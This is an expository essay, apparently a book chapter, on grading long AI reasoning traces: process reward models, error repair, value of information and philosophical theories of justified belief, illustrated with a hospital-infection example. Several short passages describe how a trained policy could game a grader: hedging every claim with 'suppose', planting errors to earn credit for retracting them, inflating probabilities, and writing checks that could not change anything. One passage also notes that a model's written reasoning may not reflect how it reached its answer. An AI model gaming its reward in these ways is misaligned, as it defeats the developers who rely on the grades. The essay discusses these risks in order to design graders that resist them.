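
Models trained to reason at length often correct themselves, and a grader that stops at the first error misses any later correction. A prompt in *GenPRM* (2025) requires ProcessBench judges to stop at the first faulty paragraph and return "Incorrect".

### Traces that repair their own mistakes

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how existing graders handle such traces. They tested three published graders on mathematical solutions that all ended in the right answer, some with no mistakes and others with mistakes that the model had corrected. The best grader, from Alibaba, classed 98% of the mistake-free solutions as correct and 88% of the corrected ones. The rate fell from 93% to 59% for a grader from the Skywork team, and from 79% to 27% for the Math-Shepherd grader.

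Part of this drop reflects a difference in definitions. The repaired solutions do contain errors, so a grader that looks for the first error is correct to flag them. But using that verdict to choose between solutions or to train a policy is a problem, because the policy gets no more reward for correcting a mistake than for leaving it in.

Yang and colleagues therefore label every step, using two rules for what follows an error. A step that builds on the mistake, such as adding 6 to 54 in the example above, is also incorrect (*error propagation*). A step is correct if it fixes the mistake, such as by changing 54 to 56, or starts a new approach without errors (*error cessation*). They had OpenAI's o1 model apply the rules. Human annotators, who had the right answers, accepted 96.3% of its labels, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The annotators rejected a label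 if either the verdict or the explanation was unreasonable.

The resulting grader picked a correct answer from 64 solutions for 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the best of five other graders. Those graders were trained on different and mostly shorter solutions, so a second experiment is more informative. It compared training on every step with training only on the steps up to the first error.

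| Training labels | MATH-500, best of 8 | MATH-500, best of 64 | 2024 AIME, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 76.4% | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions to equalise the number of labels | 77.0% | 79.2% | 16.7% |
| Every step | 78.6% | 79.2% | 23.3% |

Labelling the later steps helped when the set of solutions was held fixed. When the number of labels was held fixed instead, the results on MATH-500 were mixed, and the lead on the AIME was one or two problems out of 30. So the later steps are worth labelling, since the developer already has them, but the experiment doesn't show that a grader learns more from repaired mistakes than from additional solutions.

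Rollouts are a poor substitute for reading these traces. When Yang and colleagues had two different models complete the same 1,000 solutions, the resulting hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes more of the relevant properties. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 long traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, divided into sections of one subtask each. Annotators recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, was useful, contained an error, or reflected on earlier work, and whether any reflection was correct. They found 27% of sections redundant and about 68% of reflections useless.

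The second figure is easy to misread because He et al. call a reflection effective only if it leads to the right answer. A model that rightly doubted one step and then failed because of another would get no credit for the doubt. They had also screened the traces so that most would probably contain errors. The models date from around the start of 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

DeltaBench also tested whether other models could find the faulty sections. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 score of 40.8, and the best process reward model scored 29.2. Most graders were better at recognising calculation mistakes than strategy mistakes. This is a bad sign for the ward example, where a grader would mainly have to judge whether it was sensible to check the supplier.

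### When a reference path defines progress

Some labelling schemes mark a dead end as a fault even if every statement in it is true. *VersaPRM* instructs its labelling model to do this, but also allows it to give the best label to a reasonable approach that later proves wrong. The model receives the right answer and a reference explanation, so it can identify which approaches failed.

Agents provide clearer evidence, because their actions can be compared with a recorded path. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate websites, phone apps and a command line. They wanted a model, the critic, to estimate before each action how likely it was to advance the task, and they needed labels for the actions to score these estimates. On Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, they labeled an action productive only if it matched the one in the reference path.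 This rule marks a look at the wrong menu as unproductive, but it does the same to an equally good alternative to the reference action.

Zeng and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 relabel the actions more permissively, accepting harmless exploration and alternative routes. For an agent also based on GPT-5.4, the share of productive actions rose from 19.4% to 31.7% on Mind2Web. On AMEX, a set of phone tasks, it rose from 68.7% to 87.5%, so about 60% of the actions that had failed to match the reference now counted as productive. They caution that these figures don't show which labels are better. The model doing the relabeling also read the agent's stated reasons, and persuasive ones may have influenced its labels.

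Tasks on live websites raised a related difficulty. Each task has a few required pages or values, and when only the actions that reached one of them were credited, 13.7% of actions counted as productive. Actions that helped the agent get there received no credit. Zeng and colleagues instead credited every action up to the last required page or value that the agent reached, which roughly doubled the share. But that rule also credits pointless detours, as long as the agent later reaches another required page or value.

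Their criteria for the command line come closest to what the ward needs. A command is productive if it completes part of the task, gathers relevant information, verifies a hypothesis or narrows down the possible solutions. It is unproductive if it repeats an earlier command and reveals nothing new, or if it fails and yields no information. By this standard, finding out that the supplier was probably not to blame would count as productive.

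### Five ways to handle a false idea

If the new catheters had nothing to do with the rise, the analyst could still mention them in several ways that deserve different grades.

| What she does | What she might write | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the falsehood | "The new catheters caused the rise." | An error, even if she withdraws it later |
| Supposes it for a test | "Suppose the new catheters caused the rise." | No error; credit only if the idea is worth testing |
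| Tests it | "Then a ward with the old catheters should show no rise." | Valid if the prediction is reasonable; credit for what the result could rule out |
| Abandons it for a reason | "That ward saw a rise too, so the supplier is probably not to blame." | Valid if the evidence supports it; credit for following the evidence |
| Abandons it for no reason | "Let me think about something else." | No error and no credit |

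A false supposition isn't an error, because supposing something doesn't assert that it's true. Mathematicians prove that the square root of 2 is irrational by supposing that it is a fraction and deriving a contradiction, and a grader that checked each sentence for truth would reject the first line of the proof. In an example from *LeanPRM*, a solver who needs a number larger than an arbitrary *N* first tries *n* = 1, which obviously can't work. The formal checker rightly rejects the later step that tries to prove 1 is larger than *N*, not the proposal to consider 1.

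A policy could abuse this leniency by putting "suppose" in front of every claim, so the grader has to check whether later steps treat the supposition as a fact. The same check catches later steps that treat an idea as ruled out when it was dropped for no reason. Dropping the supplier is not a mistake in itself, but if the analyst later writes that only testing and staffing are left, that step is invalid because the supplier is still as likely an explanation as before.

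Withdrawing a false claim deserves credit, but not more than the claim lost. Otherwise a policy could profit by planting errors and removing them.

Jia and colleagues suggest a way to grade traces with retractions, although they haven't tested it. The grader would represent the reasoning as a graph, with arrows from premises to conclusions, and delete whatever the solver takes back. It would estimate the chance that the remaining graph contains an error, and a step that lowers this chance would count as an improvement. This works well for the correction of 54 to 56. But an analyst who refutes the supplier hypothesis and one who merely forgets it both leave a graph without errors, so the method would score them about equally. To tell them apart, a grader needs to measure what the analyst has learned.

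### What a test is worth before its result

Suppose that exactly one of three things caused the rise, and that before the analyst checks anything, the probability is 0.5 for the supplier, 0.3 for better detection and 0.2 for staffing. If she had to answer now, she would name the supplier and be right half the time.

Now suppose she can run a perfect test that always shows whether the supplier is to blame. Half the time it confirms the supplier, and she is certain to be right. The other half of the time it rules the supplier out. Detection then has a probability of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and becomes her best guess. Her overall chance of being right is

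0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

The test is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 before anyone knows its result. Decision theorists call this the *value of information*. For a test with possible results *r* and a set of hypotheses *h*, it is

value = Σᵣ P(*r*) maxₕ P(*h* | *r*) − maxₕ P(*h*)

The first term is the average chance that her best guess after the test is right, and the second is the chance that her current best guess is right.

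Measures of progress, whether they use a prover's success rate or the likelihood of a reference answer, depend on the result that actually occurred. Under these measures, this test would earn 0.5 if it confirmed the supplier but only 0.1 if it ruled the supplier out, because the analyst's chance of being right would then rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. She should get the average, 0.3, for choosing the test whatever the result, since she did the same work and had no influence over the outcome. She can earn separate credit for drawing the right conclusion from the result.

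A test can be an excellent choice even if it usually leads to a dead end. Under the formula, a perfect test of the most likely hypothesis is worth the probability of the second most likely, and a perfect test of any other hypothesis is worth that hypothesis's own probability. Testing detection first would therefore also be worth 0.3, even though it would rule detection out 70% of the time.

Real tests are worth less because they are sometimes wrong. Suppose comparing wards gives the right verdict on the supplier four times in five, whether or not the supplier is to blame. If the other ward shows no rise, her best guess is still the supplier, which adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to her chance of being right. If it does show a rise, her best guess is detection, which adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Her total chance of being right is 0.64, compared with 0.50 without the test, so the test is worth 0.14.

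A bare assertion gets no credit by this measure, although a reward for certainty would credit it. If the analyst would blame the supplier whatever the true cause, her claim isn't evidence and shouldn't change anyone's best guess.

The measure can undervalue preparatory steps. To see whether detection improved, the analyst needs both the number of swabs and the number of positive results. Either number alone might leave her best guess unchanged and so be worth zero, although the two together could answer the question. A grader can avoid this by valuing the two lookups as one test, provided it identifies them as parts of the same plan.

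### When an unlikely option deserves a try

Tests take time, and a policy pays for them in computation. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best way to search among options that cost something to examine. He imagined closed boxes containing prizes of unknown size. The searcher knows the cost of opening each box and the odds of each prize, may open the boxes in any order, and finally keeps the best prize found. Each box has a *reservation value* *z*, which solves

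cost = average of max(prize − *z*, 0)

A box's reservation value is the amount *z* such that, if the searcher already held a prize worth *z*, opening the box would be exactly worth its cost. Weitzman proved that the best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

The rule often favours long shots. Suppose one box contains 10, another has a 10% chance of containing 100 and is otherwise empty, and each costs 1 to open. The average prize is 10 in both. The first box has a reservation value of 9, because the gain over 9 equals the cost of opening it (10 − 9 = 1). The second has a reservation value of 90, because the expected gain over 90 is also 1 (10% of 100 − 90). The searcher should open the second box first, even though it is empty nine times in ten, because she can still fall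 back on the other.

This rule fits a choice between methods, such as several ways to attack a proof. An elegant method that usually fails may be worth trying first if the attempt takes little effort and the ordinary method remains available. The rule also justifies dropping an approach that hasn't been refuted when another now has a better prospect for the effort it takes. The rule fits the ward less well because Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, whereas ruling out the supplier makes both other causes more likely. There, the analyst can directly compare the value of each test with the effort it takes, though looking one test ahead won't always find the best sequence.

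Philosophers of science have drawn a similar distinction. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separated the question of which theory to accept from that of which to pursue. He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems so far, but may reasonably pursue a weaker one that is improving faster. Galileo's physics, for example, was worth pursuing even though it at first explained much less than Aristotle's. Charles Sanders Peirce had already argued that an improbable hypothesis may be worth testing first if the test takes little effort. Later writers, including Laurie Anne Whitt and Rune Nyrup, have examined what justifies pursuing a theory, such as how much it would explain if it were true.

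A grader can apply this by asking separately whether the evidence showed that the supplier was to blame and whether the supplier was worth checking. Either answer can be yes when the other is no. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If there were only a 5% chance that the catheters were contaminated, a perfect test would improve the analyst's chance of naming the right cause by just 0.05. But the hospital would still want the test, because a positive result would let it protect patients. To account for this, the grader would have to value the decisions that follow from an answer as well as the answer's accuracy, and somebody would have to choose those values.

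### Would paying for exploration encourage too much of it?

The redundant sections in DeltaBench suggest that reasoning models already explore more than they need to, and rewarding exploration could make this worse. Under the formula above, a test that carries no penalty never has a negative value, because the analyst can always ignore the result. The reward would therefore never discourage a policy from running another test.

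Subtracting some credit for each test changes that. If the deduction is 0.05, the perfect test of the supplier earns 0.25. Running it again earns −0.05, because the answer is already known. A perfect test of an explanation with a probability of 0.01, such as the weather, earns −0.04. The analyst's chance of being right starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so if the probabilities are sound, the total credit for all her tests is at most 0.5 on average.

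The grader should also credit a check only for what it could have ruled out. Models often write that they will double-check a result and then declare it correct. The grader can look for a possible finding that would have led the policy to revise the result. If there is none, the check gets no credit, however careful it sounds.

None of this has much experimental support yet. Yang and colleagues trained a grader on labels for errors and repairs, and Zeng and colleagues worked with fixed models. Neither team trained a policy to choose informative tests, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to evade the penalties.

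### Unverified probabilities

All these values depend on probabilities that no one has checked. If the policy supplies them, it can earn reward by giving a silly explanation too high a probability at first and then ruling it out. A separate judge has less incentive to inflate the probabilities but may still get them wrong.

A perfect test of the supplier is worth at least 0.1 as long as the supplier and at least one rival each have a probability of 0.1 or more. Two judges could therefore disagree widely about the likely cause and still agree that the supplier was worth a quick check.

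Test results are often observable even when the final answer is not. The hospital can check whether infections rose on the other ward without knowing why they rose. If a judge predicts that a certain kind of comparison will count against the suspected cause 70% of the time, a developer can collect many such comparisons and see how often they do. This checks the judge's predictions about results, but how strongly a rise on another ward should count against the supplier remains a matter of judgment.

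Records of earlier tasks made the estimates of Zeng and colleagues' critic more accurate. On Mind2Web, with actions labelled according to the reference path, GPT-5.4's estimates differed from the actual rate of productive actions by 0.318 on average without such records. The gap fell to 0.176, which is still large, when the model was given similar past actions, what had followed them, and how confident it had been.

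### Keeping hindsight out of the grade

A judge who knows that the supplier was innocent will find it hard to say how reasonable the suspicion was. Zeng and colleagues' method has this weakness. A model labels past actions after seeing the complete record of a task, and it is instructed to count an action as unproductive if the agent had to retry or change its approach. A well-chosen test that ruled something out could therefore be labeled unproductive. The critic judges each new action before seeing the result, but it consults these labels, so hindsight can still influence its judgment.

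A developer can reduce the problem by grading a test in two passes. In the first, the judge reads the trace only up to the choice of test and estimates what the test is worth. In the second, it reads the result and decides whether the analyst responded sensibly, still without seeing how the trace ends. This keeps the judge from learning the answer from the trace, though a judge that already knows the answer may still be biased.

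The ward analysis as written doesn't allow this, because step 3 reports the comparison and its result together. The developer could require the policy to state each test, and which result would change its conclusion, before carrying it out. When an agent looks up records, the test and the result are easy to separate because the result arrives only after the request. A policy that reasons entirely in text might have worked out the result before it stated the test, in which case the statement would show only that it could describe a sensible investigation.

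## What do theories of justified belief require of a reasoning step?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a belief is justified by its history, its consequences or the believer's evidence. If we judge the analyst's check of the supplier by what she knew when she chose it, we take a side in that dispute. The philosophers' theories are about beliefs, and it is debatable whether language models have any. But much of the philosophy still applies to reasoning steps, because a step usually makes a claim that is true or false, and some process led to that claim.

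### Reliable processes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, noticed that a belief can be certain to be true and still be unjustified. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. A mathematical truth can't be false, but Nelson's belief in it is still unjustified. Goldman concluded that the fault lies in how Nelson formed the belief.

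He then observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to truth. He proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This theory is called *process reliabilism*. On this theory, justification comes in degrees, so a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards justifies a belief better than a distant glimpse. A reliable process can sometimes go wrong, so a justified belief can be false.

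According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), one lasting attraction of reliabilism is that it explains justification in terms of reliability, which we can understand without first understanding justification. Similarly, a developer can count how often a method leads to true claims without first deciding what good reasoning is.

Inference needs a different measure. Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, and counting those would make the reasoning look unreliable. Goldman therefore called a process *conditionally reliable* if its conclusions tend to be true when the beliefs it starts from are true. His theory has two main clauses:

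- A belief from a process that doesn't start from other beliefs, such as perception, is justified if the process is reliable.
- A belief from a process that does start from other beliefs, such as inference, is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and those other beliefs are justified.

Suppose a method of inferring causes from hospital records gives true conclusions 95% of the time when the records are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong. If 60% of the records are right, 65% of its conclusions are true. A rule of thumb that ignores the records and always names better detection as the cause might be right 70% of the time. The rule of thumb would then be right more often, but the method based on records is the better way to reason, and its conditional reliability of 95% reflects this.

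### Good steps from bad premises

The second clause lets a grader ask separately whether a step's reasoning is good and whether its premises are justified. In the earlier calculation of 7 × 8 + 6, adding 6 to the wrong product was good reasoning from a bad premise. Mukherjee and colleagues draw much the same distinction with their term *accumulation error*.

Goldman considered judging people only on the last stage of their reasoning, because someone who reasons soundly from unjustified beliefs has done as well as we could expect from that starting point. He called this view *terminal-phase reliabilism*, but noted that knowledge requires the whole history of a belief to be sound. Both standards are useful in grading. A developer can use the first to find which step introduced a fault and correct the policy. The hospital needs the second, because it has to know whether the whole analysis supports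 step 6.

In a footnote, Goldman acknowledged that a series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole, even though his theory would count the final belief as justified. He said that our ordinary idea of justification developed without attention to this problem, and that one could strengthen the theory to avoid it. A grader of long reasoning traces would need the stronger version.

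The theory also requires that the good process caused the belief. Goldman distinguished between a belief that a person holds for good reasons (justified *ex post*) and one that she could justifiably form from what she already has in mind (justified *ex ante*). A reader of a trace can at best tell whether the written steps would support the conclusion. Yu and colleagues found that a model's answer is sometimes fixed before it writes the reasoning, so a good written argument may not have contributed to the answer.

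### Reliability without a reason to trust it

In 1980, Laurence BonJour challenged reliabilism with imaginary clairvoyants. One of them, Samantha, believes through her clairvoyance that the President is in New York, despite strong evidence that he is in Washington. Her clairvoyance is reliable and her belief is true, but it seems irrational of her to ignore the evidence.

Goldman had already discussed a similar case. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that his memories from the age of seven are not real, but he continues to believe the memories. To explain why these beliefs are unjustified, Goldman added the condition that the person must not have another reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. He meant processes such as recalling and thinking through evidence the person already had, not gathering more. An analyst would fail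 this condition by ignoring a staffing report supplied with the question, but not if the report had never been supplied.

BonJour's harder case is Norman, whose reliable clairvoyant power also leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Norman has no evidence for or against either the belief or his having the power. BonJour argued that it is irrational to hold a belief that one has no reason to think true. If so, Norman's belief is unjustified, and reliability isn't enough to justify a belief.

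Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has evidence that should make him suspicious of his belief, because if he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed signs of it before. BonJour's principle is also open to question. Goldman had pointed out in 1979 that animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, though some of their beliefs are surely justified. Wallis argues in *Internalism and Irrationality* that BonJour's cases wrongly assume that a person's perspective is easy to separate from his psychological processes.

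Whichever side is right about Norman, the hospital would need evidence that the grader is reliable. If nobody has tested the grader, the hospital has no reason to trust its scores, even if they are accurate.

### Careful reasoning in a deceptive world

In the early 1980s, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen questioned whether justification requires reliability. In their thought experiment, someone has the same experiences as us and reasons the same way, but a demon causes all her experiences, and nearly everything she believes about the world is false. If our beliefs are justified, hers seem to be too, because she responds to the same experiences in the same way. But the processes that form her beliefs are unreliable. Philosophers call this the *new evil demon problem*.

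Goldman's 1979 paper contains two possible replies, although he was discussing a different case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking reliable. One is to measure a process's reliability only in environments that nobody manipulates. The other is to measure it in the actual world, even when judging someone in an imaginary one. Under either reply, the victim's beliefs would be justified, assuming that perception is reliable in our world.

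The second reply has a problem if a demon controls the actual world. Goldman raised this problem for wishful thinking and suggested that we call beliefs justified when we *believe* their processes are reliable, even if we are mistaken. This may explain how people use the word "justified", but it doesn't help a developer find out whether a process is reliable.

A milder version of the problem could arise on the ward if someone had forged the laboratory records. The analyst's statement that testing changed might then be false through no fault of hers. A grader could still count the step as justified, because reading such records is reliable when nobody has tampered with them. Someone would also have to tell the hospital that the premise was false, because her good reasoning wouldn't make the conclusion safe to act on.

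### What does a good process add to a true answer?

Most people think that knowing something is better than being right by luck. The *swamping problem* is the difficulty of explaining why in terms of reliability. If a reliable process is valuable only because it leads to true beliefs, it seems to add nothing once a belief is true. Linda Zagzebski compared this to a good cup of espresso, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine.

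Goldman and Erik Olsson proposed one solution in 2009, which is that someone who reached a true belief by a reliable process is likely to use the process again and form more true beliefs. Other philosophers, including Sosa in *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, deny that everything good in our thinking is good only because it promotes truth.

The same question arises when a model gets the right total for the odd numbers from 1 to 199 by falsely claiming that any hundred numbers average 100. The false step doesn't make the total less correct, but the method will fail on most other sums, which is a reason to discourage it in training. Goldman and Olsson's solution therefore suits a developer who wants a policy that can solve new problems.

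The swamping argument assumes that the answer is true. The hospital can't assume that the conclusion about the ward is true, so the quality of the reasoning still matters as evidence.

### Beliefs that lead to other truths

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to any theory that justifies beliefs by how well they promote good ends such as truth. In one of his examples, an atheist scientist can get a research grant only if he comes to believe in God. The grant would let him form many true beliefs and correct many false ones. A theory that simply counted true and false beliefs would recommend believing in God, but that belief would clearly be unjustified.

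Berker compares this to sacrificing one person to benefit several others. Some people defend such trades in ethics, but he argues that when we judge whether one belief is justified, we should never count the truth of beliefs about other matters. He calls this the *separateness of propositions*.

Process reliabilism avoids the problem in the grant example because it counts only the beliefs that a process produces directly. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014) defend this restriction in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*. Seeing a book on a shelf may lead someone to read it and learn a lot, but what she learns doesn't show how reliably she recognises books. Berker finds the restriction arbitrary, partly because Goldman and Olsson's solution to the swamping problem depends on later effects.

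Labels based on rollouts lack this restriction. The false claim about averages gets a high label because it leads to the right total. This counts the truth of the total in favor of the false claim, which is the kind of trade-off Berker rejects. A reliabilist couldn't defend the label either, because the step's direct output is the false claim. This is an objection to treating the label as a measure of justification, not to using it to produce more right answers, as Setlur and colleagues do.

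### A process that always gives the same answer

Berker also has a counterexample to process reliabilism itself. Suppose someone concludes that a whole number isn't prime every time they consider one. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, so over a long enough range this person is nearly always right. Process reliabilism seems to imply that they are justified even in believing that 7 isn't prime.

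Goldman replied that people mostly ask about small numbers, many of which are prime. The process would be right for only 75% of the numbers from 1 to 100. *Reply to Goldman* (Berker, 2015) therefore uses numbers with at least three digits, and a footnote suggests a maximum of 30 digits. About 98.5% of numbers in that range aren't prime. The example matters to Berker because the process is highly reliable overall but always wrong about a small group of cases.

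Goldman also suggested restricting the theory to processes that can take any subject matter as input. Berker objects that this would exclude sight and hearing, and that it might not exclude the process in his example, since the restriction doesn't cover conclusions. If a process also had to be able to produce conclusions about anything, almost nothing but deduction would qualify.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn accept that the belief about 7 is justified, provided the process is equally likely to be applied to any number. They compare it to believing that nobody stole your car last night because thefts are rare in your area. The belief is no longer justified if the person also knows that only 1 and 7 divide 7.

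This defence is plausible for someone who has only statistics to go on, but a grader can read the step it is grading. If 98% of steps are sound, a grader that approves everything is right 98% of the time. Yet its approval of a plainly faulty step is unjustified even by Goldman's standards if it could have checked the step. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a grader's reliability. ProcessBench's F1 score avoids this flaw.

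### Judging a step by the evidence available

The main rival to reliabilism is evidentialism, which Feldman and Conee defended in *Evidentialism* (1985). On this view, a belief is justified at a given time if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. The demon's victim is justified because her beliefs fit her experiences. Norman isn't, because he has no evidence about the President. The scientist isn't either, because a grant is not evidence that God exists.

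Evidentialists can still value truth. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes one way to connect evidence and truth, on which people should follow the evidence because it gives them the best chance of believing what is true.

Under evidentialism, a grader should judge each step by the evidence available when the policy wrote it. If the hospital later learned that staffing caused the rise, that would show step 6 was false, but wouldn't make it any less reasonable at the time. Step 6 would still have gone beyond the analyst's evidence even if better detection turned out to be the cause. Evidentialism therefore supports hiding the end of a trace from a judge assessing an earlier step.

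Reliabilism and evidentialism often lead to the same grade, but not always.

| Step | Process reliabilism | Evidentialism |
|---|---|---|
| Sound inference from forged records | Justified if reliability is measured where nobody tampers with records | Justified if nothing suggested a forgery |
| Correct fact recalled from training, with no support given | Justified if such recall is usually right | Depends on whether recall counts as evidence |
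| Conclusion that overlooks a relevant report in the prefix | Unjustified if thinking about the report would have changed it | Unjustified if the report tips the balance of evidence |
| False claim that happens to lead to the right answer | Unjustified if the process usually produces false claims | Unjustified if the evidence didn't support the claim |

The second row reflects an old objection to evidentialism. People often remember a fact after forgetting how they learned it. Goldman thought such a belief could stay justified because it had a good history, even if the person could no longer defend it. An evidentialist might reply that a clear memory is itself evidence. The judge can't see which training texts a language model's recalled fact came from, so it must either accept recalled facts as evidence or require the trace to support them.

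Evidentialism also gives little guidance on how hard someone should look for evidence. An analyst who never asked about staffing might draw a conclusion that fits everything she knows. A grader that judged only this fit would miss her failure to ask. It would still miss it if it applied Goldman's added condition, because that condition doesn't require anyone to gather new evidence.

### Getting it right through skill

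Virtue theories judge beliefs by the abilities or character of the believer. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, *virtue reliabilism* focuses on how well a person's intellectual traits, or her performance in forming a belief, lead to truth. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target, show skill, or hit the target *because* of the skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill.

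This helps with the swamping problem, because success through skill seems to be worth more than success through luck. It also explains what is wrong with simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The answer is right, but not because of skill in arithmetic. Nobody can confirm that the analyst's conclusion about the ward is correct. A grader could still assess her skill, though one trace may not be enough to do so.

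Other virtue theorists emphasise character traits such as carefulness and open-mindedness. These traits apply to how a person investigates as well as to what she concludes, so these theorists can criticise the analyst for never considering staffing. But traits are tendencies, and a single careful step isn't strong evidence that a policy is careful in general.

Whether step 6 shows skill also depends on which ability the grader has in mind, since the analyst may be good at reading infection records but bad at comparing causes. Reliabilists face a similar difficulty in deciding how to describe a process.

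### Which process led to the belief?

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine Smith looking out of a window on a sunny afternoon and seeing a maple tree. The events that led to her belief happened only once, so we can only measure how often a general type of process leads to truth. But the same events belong to many types, such as seeing, recognising a tree by its leaves, and identifying the species of a tree behind a solid object (here, a window). These types differ widely in reliability, so until reliabilists choose one, their theory doesn't imply whether Smith's belief is justified.

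Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must choose process types by a principle rather than case by case, its results must match sensible judgments about justification, and it must explain justification by the reliability of the process. Sorting all beliefs into those based on adequate evidence and those based on inadequate evidence would fail the third condition, because that is evidentialism, which explains justification by the evidence instead.

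Everyday descriptions don't meet these conditions because the same process fits too many of them, and many are too broad. For example, "a quick glance" describes both how someone sees that there is a tree in the garden and how they judge the number of its leaves, but a glance is only enough for the first. Scientific categories don't settle which description to use either, since the same events can be an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process.

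Juan Comesaña proposed solving reliabilism's generality problem by looking at the evidence on which a person bases a belief. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this solution fails and leads reliabilism to further wrong verdicts, while evidentialism has no parallel problem.

The philosopher Michael Bishop argues that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. When someone defends a belief by saying they reached it by a reliable method, even an evidentialist assessing that defence has to decide which description of the method matters. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes Bishop's argument and maintains that process reliabilism faces a generality problem of its own.

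### Trusting a grader because of its record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply reliabilism to computer simulations. A simulation may involve far too many calculations for anyone to check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who doesn't know all the parts of it that matter to whether its results are justified. Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in trusting the results if the simulation is a reliable process. They call this view *computational reliabilism* and discuss four sources of support:

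- checks that the program works as intended and that its results match the real world (*verification and validation*);
- tests of whether the results hold up under different assumptions (*robustness analysis*);
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the view to algorithms more generally and contrasts it with approaches that justify trust by showing how an algorithm computes its results. A language model used as a grader is also opaque, so its users might reasonably rely on similar support. But nobody can check its verdicts on the ward conclusion against the true cause, and its past success on other questions helps only if those questions are relevantly similar.

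Trusting a grader on uncheckable questions because it did well on checkable ones is therefore a reliabilist inference that depends on how we classify the questions. Even "mathematics" can be too broad a class. uPRM was much better at recognising sound solutions to grade-school problems than to Olympiad-level ones, so its average score across both sets would be too low for the first and too high for the second. The ward question differs from both kinds of problem because its conclusion depends on weighing incomplete evidence.

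Suppose a grader has judged 1,000 steps whose correctness is known. It was right on 95% of the 900 steps involving arithmetic but only 60% of the 100 that drew conclusions about causes. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but 60% is a better guide to how well it would judge step 6. If 20 of the steps about causes concerned hospitals and it judged ten of them correctly, that record is even more relevant. But with so few cases, its true accuracy on such steps could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Goldman noted that a type so narrow that it includes only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

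Conee and Feldman's first condition is also useful here. The developer should choose the class for a stated reason before looking at the scores. Otherwise, she could pick the class that makes the grader look best. The class should also reflect whatever affects the grader's mistakes. If persuasive wording makes the grader accept false steps, its record on plainly written mathematics is a poor guide to how it will judge a polished report.

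Past outbreaks whose causes investigators later established would be a more relevant test of the grader than Olympiad problems. The grader could judge each analysis using only the evidence available at the time, and the developer could compare its verdicts with the investigators' findings. But investigators may have settled these cases because the evidence was unusually clear, so the grader could do well on them and still misjudge the ward analysis.
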